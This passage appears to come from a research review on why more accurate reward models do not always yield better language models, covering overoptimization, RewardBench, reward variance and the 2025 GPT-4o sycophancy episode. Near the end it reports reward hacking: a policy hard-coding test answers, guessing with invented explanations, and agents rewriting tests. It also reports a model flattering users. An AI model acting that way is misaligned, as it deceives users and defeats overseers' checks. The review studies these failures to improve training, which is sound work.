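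These two causes need different remedies. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into k rounds, each with fresh labels and a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. This recovers only the loss that β describes, not the loss from noise.

A shortage of data is another cause. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved that no method of learning from the comparisons can beat this rate in a simplified setting where knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Real reward models generalize between similar answers, so the proof may be too pessimistic, but it suggests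 that a better training objective cannot make up for missing data.

Lambert and Calandra concede that the mismatches may arise because human preferences have no formal objective. If so, researchers can measure how much different proxies disagree, but not how far a reward model is from the true goal.

The term "objective mismatch" adds a warning about how engineers choose reward models, whereas overoptimization concerns a single training run that goes on for too long. An engineer could pick the more accurate of two reward models and end up with a worse language model, even after stopping both runs at their best point. For this reason, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of the 2026 course. Experiments can test whether more accurate reward models produce better language models, but in 2023 Lambert and Calandra had no direct test to cite.

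## 2024 to 2026: tests of whether better reward models give better language models

### A benchmark for reward models

Before 2024, developers mostly judged a reward model by training a language model against it and examining the answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the drawbacks of this method. Training is expensive and noisy, and the outcome depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward model. Human approval is both the training signal and the test, so training and evaluation tend to fail together.

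Lambert, who had called for better tests in 2023, helped build one that was easier to run. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen answer higher. Many rejected answers contain a definite fault, such as a bug in a program, so disagreement between annotators limits accuracy less than on older test sets. The best of more than 80 models scored 89.0 overall but only 76.8 on the harder chat questions.

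RewardBench made accuracy easy to compare, and in October 2024 two groups tested whether it predicts the quality of the resulting policy.

### The 2024 experiments

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the "gold" standard while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

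(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy and π\* the policy optimized against the gold model. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model.

The proxy's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-N sampling and 0.64 under PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for correlations of this size, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. The experiment may also overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because its reward models differed only in random label noise, whereas real ones also differ in systematic biases that a policy can exploit.

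The choice of test items affected the correlation. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the reward model had to distinguish very good answers from middling ones, while for best-of-N, distinguishing middling answers from poor ones was more informative. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO changes the policy more, so its answers move into the range that the gold model ranks highly. Testing with several answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation, even with the same labelling budget.

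In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of training. On relevance, factuality and completeness, the best language models were trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because it comes from one dataset and one reward-model architecture, and the policies were scored by other reward models rather than by people. Those scoring models were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. On two of the three tasks, the reward model that led to the best policy also gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, a result that anticipated later work.

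### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed mathematically why an accurate reward model can still fail to improve a policy much. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample answers from the policy, then make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how far the answer's score is from the average. If all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

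The relevant quantity is the reward variance. For a prompt x, it is

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

where y is an answer drawn from the policy and r̄(x) is the average score of such answers. The main theorem states that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

C · (average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3).

C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound applies to both true quality and the reward model's score. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

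Earlier work had shown that low reward variance implies a small gradient, but a small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for some time.

Suppose that answer b is truly better than a, and a is better than c. The policy writes a and b about equally often and c almost never. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

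| | a | b | c | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 of 3 | 0.09 |

With two equally likely answers, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores. Model 2's variance is 3,600 times Model 1's, and the cube root of 3,600 is about 15, so the variance term in the bound is about 15 times larger for Model 1. Model 1's scores cover a wider range overall, mostly because c's score is far from the others, but this adds little variance because the policy almost never produces c. Model 2's error of ranking c above a does little harm for the same reason.

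The lower bound only limits how fast training can be, but in this example we can also calculate the actual ratio of training times. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter and there is no KL penalty, the odds of b against a grow at a rate proportional to the gap in scores, so training with Model 1 takes 60 times as long as with Model 2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, even the best policy under Model 1 writes b only 55% of the time, while the best policy under Model 2 writes it almost always.

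The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. Some further results also assume that each answer has its own parameter, so learning about one answer has no direct effect on similar ones. Under that assumption, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy.

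Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues expect accurate reward models to be less vulnerable to reward hacking, which matters more the longer training lasts. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores counts.

For their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had these correlations with the properties of the six models:

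| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and both kinds of accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six models, one of which was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow to learn from. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

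Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on several language models with up to about 3 billion. No reward model was best for every language model. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every language model, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

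### Better benchmarks, and what they predict

Malik, Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them questions from real users that had not appeared in other benchmarks. In most categories, a reward model has to score one correct answer higher than three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

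One category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model earns credit there if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers. Unlike accuracy, this measure depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order of the scores.

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This is strong evidence that accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N sampling.

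The benchmark predicted the results of training less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models led to poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. These policies performed about as well as a model trained by direct preference optimization on the same preference data, which scored 60.3.

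Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse. Performance dropped sharply when developers had built the reward model and the policy from different starting models, even closely related ones. Some of the mismatched reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues found the same weak link to PPO results with other benchmarks, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

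Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged and uses only the order of the scores. PPO also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, and it gradually changes the answers that the reward model scores. Either difference could explain why accuracy predicts the results of one method better than the other, but the experiment does not show which causes the lineage effect.

Other researchers have tried to design benchmarks around the outcome of training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the full training process, collected human preferences between the resulting models on a public platform, and looked for the reward-model measures that best matched those preferences. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's performance in bad cases predicts the outcome of training better than its average performance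 does. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend using the degree of overoptimization to help design benchmarks, but not as the end goal.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants, and describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of policy quality. The rank correlation between reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and policy results was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those of two earlier personalized benchmarks, but they were calculated from six reward models, too few to distinguish such values from zero. They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy comes from hundreds of comparisons, which makes each model's accuracy more certain but leaves the correlation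 based on six models.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before naming the better answer, so researchers can check the reasoning as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the evaluation scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while those of the other policy kept improving.

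The two reward models differed in how often their reasons for a correct verdict matched a reference judgement. A reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply to a clinical one, for example, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, the reasons did not match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score, the share of comparisons in which the reward model's verdict and reasons are both right. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' average results, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy.

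This contrast is tentative. The correlations rest on only about seven reward models, whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lie between about 73% and 76%, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. RRM-32B also has a large influence. Without it, the published averages give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of the gap seems to come from one collapsed run. Accuracy did not predict that collapse, but a single run cannot show how often such failures occur.

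Lai and colleagues also have an interest in the score, because their proposed training method optimizes it. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to prepare the reference judgements and to assess whether the reasons matched them, so the score may partly measure agreement with Gemini, though they checked its assessments against human annotators. The training results offer some independent support for the score. Rewarding correct reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the policy's average from 57.6 to 59.7 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and from 59.4 to 61.7 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

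### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

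OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of the sycophantic model. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

In the terms of the 2023 paper, the mismatch was between what the company rewarded, what it measured and what it wanted. A more accurate model of users' ratings might not have helped, because the ratings themselves favoured agreement. The A/B tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were prone to the same error as the reward, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had warned. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and gives no experiment that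 isolates the effect of the ratings.

In his 2026 course, Lambert treats the incident as overoptimization. His intuition is that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve, in this case user approval.

### When programs check the answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or tests the code. This method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, removes the error that comes from predicting human preferences, but two of the three links from the 2023 paper remain in a changed form.

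The policy can still exploit the reward. If a test checks a sorting program on only three lists, a policy can earn full reward by writing a program that stores the three sorted lists. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that looks only at final answers gives the same reward for sound reasoning as for a lucky guess with an invented explanation. Models that act as agents may also rewrite the tests. Lambert sees such behaviour as today's form of overoptimization.

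The reward can also differ from the evaluations and from what users want, and a more reliable checker does not help with qualities it does not check. For example, code that passes every test may be hard to maintain, and a correct answer may come with a misleading explanation.

The theorem of Razin and colleagues does not require a learned reward, so reward variance matters here too. If a policy solves a problem with probability p and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Even a perfectly accurate checker therefore gives the policy little to learn from on problems it almost always or almost never solves.

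### How others have received the idea

More researchers have taken up the concern than have used the term "objective mismatch". Ma and colleagues use "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and cite Gao and colleagues and Wen and colleagues for it instead of Lambert and Calandra. Wang and colleagues use the same term for the difference between the true and the measured reward of a single answer. They attribute reward hacking to "proxy compression", the loss of information when a single score represents many human values. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* treats the weak link between benchmark scores and the quality of trained policies as a problem in evaluating evaluators.

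These papers differ on what developers should fix. Razin and colleagues point to the spread of the scores, Malik and colleagues to the match between reward model and policy, and Lai and colleagues to the reasons behind a verdict. None recommends giving up accuracy, and Malik and colleagues call a good score on an accuracy benchmark necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

Lambert's 2026 course still uses the original term, objective mismatch, as a recurring way to think about the later stages of language-model training. It describes the RLHF version as the 2020 problem "one level up". Lambert calls accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which he helped to create, "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model is itself learned from data that only partly capture people's preferences.
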